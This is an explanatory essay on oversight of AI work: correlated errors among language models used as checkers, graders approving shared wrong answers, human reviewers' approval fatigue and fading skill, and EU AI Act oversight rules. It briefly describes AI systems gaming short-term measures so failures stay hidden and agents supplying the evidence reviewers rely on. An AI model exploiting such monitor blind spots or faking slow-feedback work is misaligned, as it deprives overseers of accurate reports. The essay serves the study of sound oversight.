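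Catalini and colleagues warn that work with slow feedback is "dangerously easy to fake," because an AI system can do well on short-term measures while the real failure stays hidden for years. For example, a business plan might improve this quarter's figures but harm the company later. People have always been able to do this too, but with AI the amount of such work can grow much faster than the number of people able to judge it.

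### Why a second AI may miss the same errors

An obvious response is to have one AI check another. A second AI is cheap, doesn't get tired and may know more law or medicine than most human reviewers. In an extension of their model, Catalini and colleagues set the cost of checking a task at that of a human check or an AI check, whichever is lower. As computing power grows, AI checks get cheaper, so employers can afford to check more of their work and the share that counts as verified rises.

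But the share of work that has passed a check means little if the AI checking the work has the same blind spots as the AI that did it. Catalini and colleagues call the result "false confidence" because more errors can get through while the share looks stable.

Suppose each AI checker misses 10 percent of errors. If two checkers are independent, the second misses 10 percent of what the first missed, so together they miss 1 percent. If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 10 percent. The table also shows a mixed case, in which every checker misses the same 4 of every 100 errors and independently misses 6 of the other 96.

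| Number of checkers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed in the mixed case | Errors missed if blind spots are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 10% |

In the mixed case, two checkers would miss 44 errors in 1,000, but a manager who assumed they were independent would expect them to miss 10. Adding a third checker would hardly help.

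### How far the errors of different models overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap with multiple-choice questions, comparing 71 models on one set and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first set and 42 percent on the second. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 33 and 13 percent of the time.

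Errors overlapped more among models from the same company, but using models from different companies did not eliminate the overlap. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade others. A grader that gives the same wrong answer as the model it is grading marks that answer as correct. Suppose the grader also gets half of the questions the other model missed wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 percent of that half. It would approve 30 percent of the other model's errors. In the study, graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong.

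A more recent test had a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. When 15 models voted on each question, the majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent.

Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the models had the right answer. Someone who could always recognize the right answer when a model gave it would have made errors on 1.6 percent of the questions, compared with 9.5 percent for the best model. This suggests that a verifier can be valuable even when AI does most of the work. However, some of the gap between the vote and the best model may come from including weaker models in the vote.

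Models can also consistently get the same questions wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it with high confidence. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, and some of the questions may have been faulty. If an answer key was wrong, the answer the models agreed on may have been right.

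These studies are limited evidence about checking, because answering a multiple-choice question differs from examining a finished piece of work, perhaps by running code or looking up sources. The share of matching wrong answers also leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by taking all the cases in which at least one model is wrong and measuring the share in which both give the same wrong answer. A firm could use this measure to choose a checker that fails differently from the AI it checks.

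Missing the same errors also matters less if checkers miss few of them. Two checkers that both miss the same 1 percent of errors are better than two independent ones that each miss 20 percent, because the independent pair still misses 4 percent. AI checking can therefore be very useful even when models miss some of the same errors, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. Somebody has to know the right answers to a sample of cases to measure how many errors the models miss together.

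*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* describes a practical version of this. Three models from different companies sorted the developers' survey answers into categories. Their agreement was typically 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. One of the researchers then sorted 50 of the answers without seeing the models' choices, and the agreement with the models was 0.87. This human sample took only 15 percent of the work and provided some independent evidence against a misreading shared by all the models, which comparing them only with each other could not have ruled out.

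### How well people review AI's work

Human reviewers can also miss errors. People tend to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming an opinion, according to research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Some mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy. People who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

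Experience does not fully protect against this. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time, but developers who use them rely on evidence the agent may have produced itself instead of their own judgment.

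Reviewing also takes a lot of time. In a study by Mozannar et al., cited in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, checking suggestions took up the largest share of programmers' sessions with an AI assistant. A separate study by He et al. found that software projects sped up for a while after adopting the AI coding tool Cursor, but their code became more complex and set off more automatic warnings, which contributed to a later slowdown. Reviewers had apparently accepted code that later caused problems.

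Developers also misjudge how much AI helps them. Becker and colleagues found that developers working on their own projects took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Asking reviewers how well they are doing is therefore not enough.

None of these four studies measured what share of errors people catch. A firm could measure this by planting known errors in the work and counting how many its reviewers find. Without such a test, declining skill can make the machine look better. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 changes to a program, and 50 contain a serious error. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors report 40 and let 10 through. If their skill fades and they catch only 40 percent, they report 20 and let 30 through. The manager sees reported errors fall by half and may conclude that the AI has improved.

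Developers often train AI models on human feedback, so if reviewers approve flawed work, the next model may learn to produce more of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of such a feedback loop. The loop would favor the errors people are worst at noticing.

### Whether reviewing keeps the skill alive

People who review code all day still practice reading other people's solutions, looking for weak points and imagining how a program might fail. But they no longer have to find a solution themselves or fix their own mistakes. The programmers who worked without AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment probably learned to find errors partly by fixing their own. They were learning a new tool, however, and experienced reviewers may need less of this practice to keep a skill than beginners need to acquire it.

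When reviewers see the AI's answer probably matters too. A radiologist who examines a scan before seeing the AI's opinion has to make a diagnosis, while one who sees the opinion first may only look for reasons to disagree. Judging the case first should preserve more skill and reduce the AI's influence, but it gives up much of the time the AI was meant to save. An employer could require it for a random tenth of cases, which would also regularly measure unaided performance.

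To test whether reviewing code is enough to maintain the skill needed to check it, a firm could randomly assign some developers to review AI-written code full time and others to write a fifth of their code themselves. After a year, both groups would look for planted errors without AI. If they did equally well, reviewing alone would have been enough, even if the reviewers had become slower at writing code.

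### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to reduce the risks of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, override it and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most systems.

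These articles do not specify how overseers should keep their competence. The Act has no general equivalent of the US practice requirements for pilots and reactor operators, and it does not require overseers to be tested without the machine to reveal any loss of skill.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticizes rules of this kind for barely addressing whether people can realistically do what the rules require. It recommends that employers rotate overseers before their attention fades, train them to recognize fatigue and give them ways to maintain their skill in the underlying work. It also recommends that developers add pauses at important decisions. These measures seem sensible, but a regulator would still need to test whether overseers catch errors, because a tired or unskilled person can still approve a mistake after a pause.
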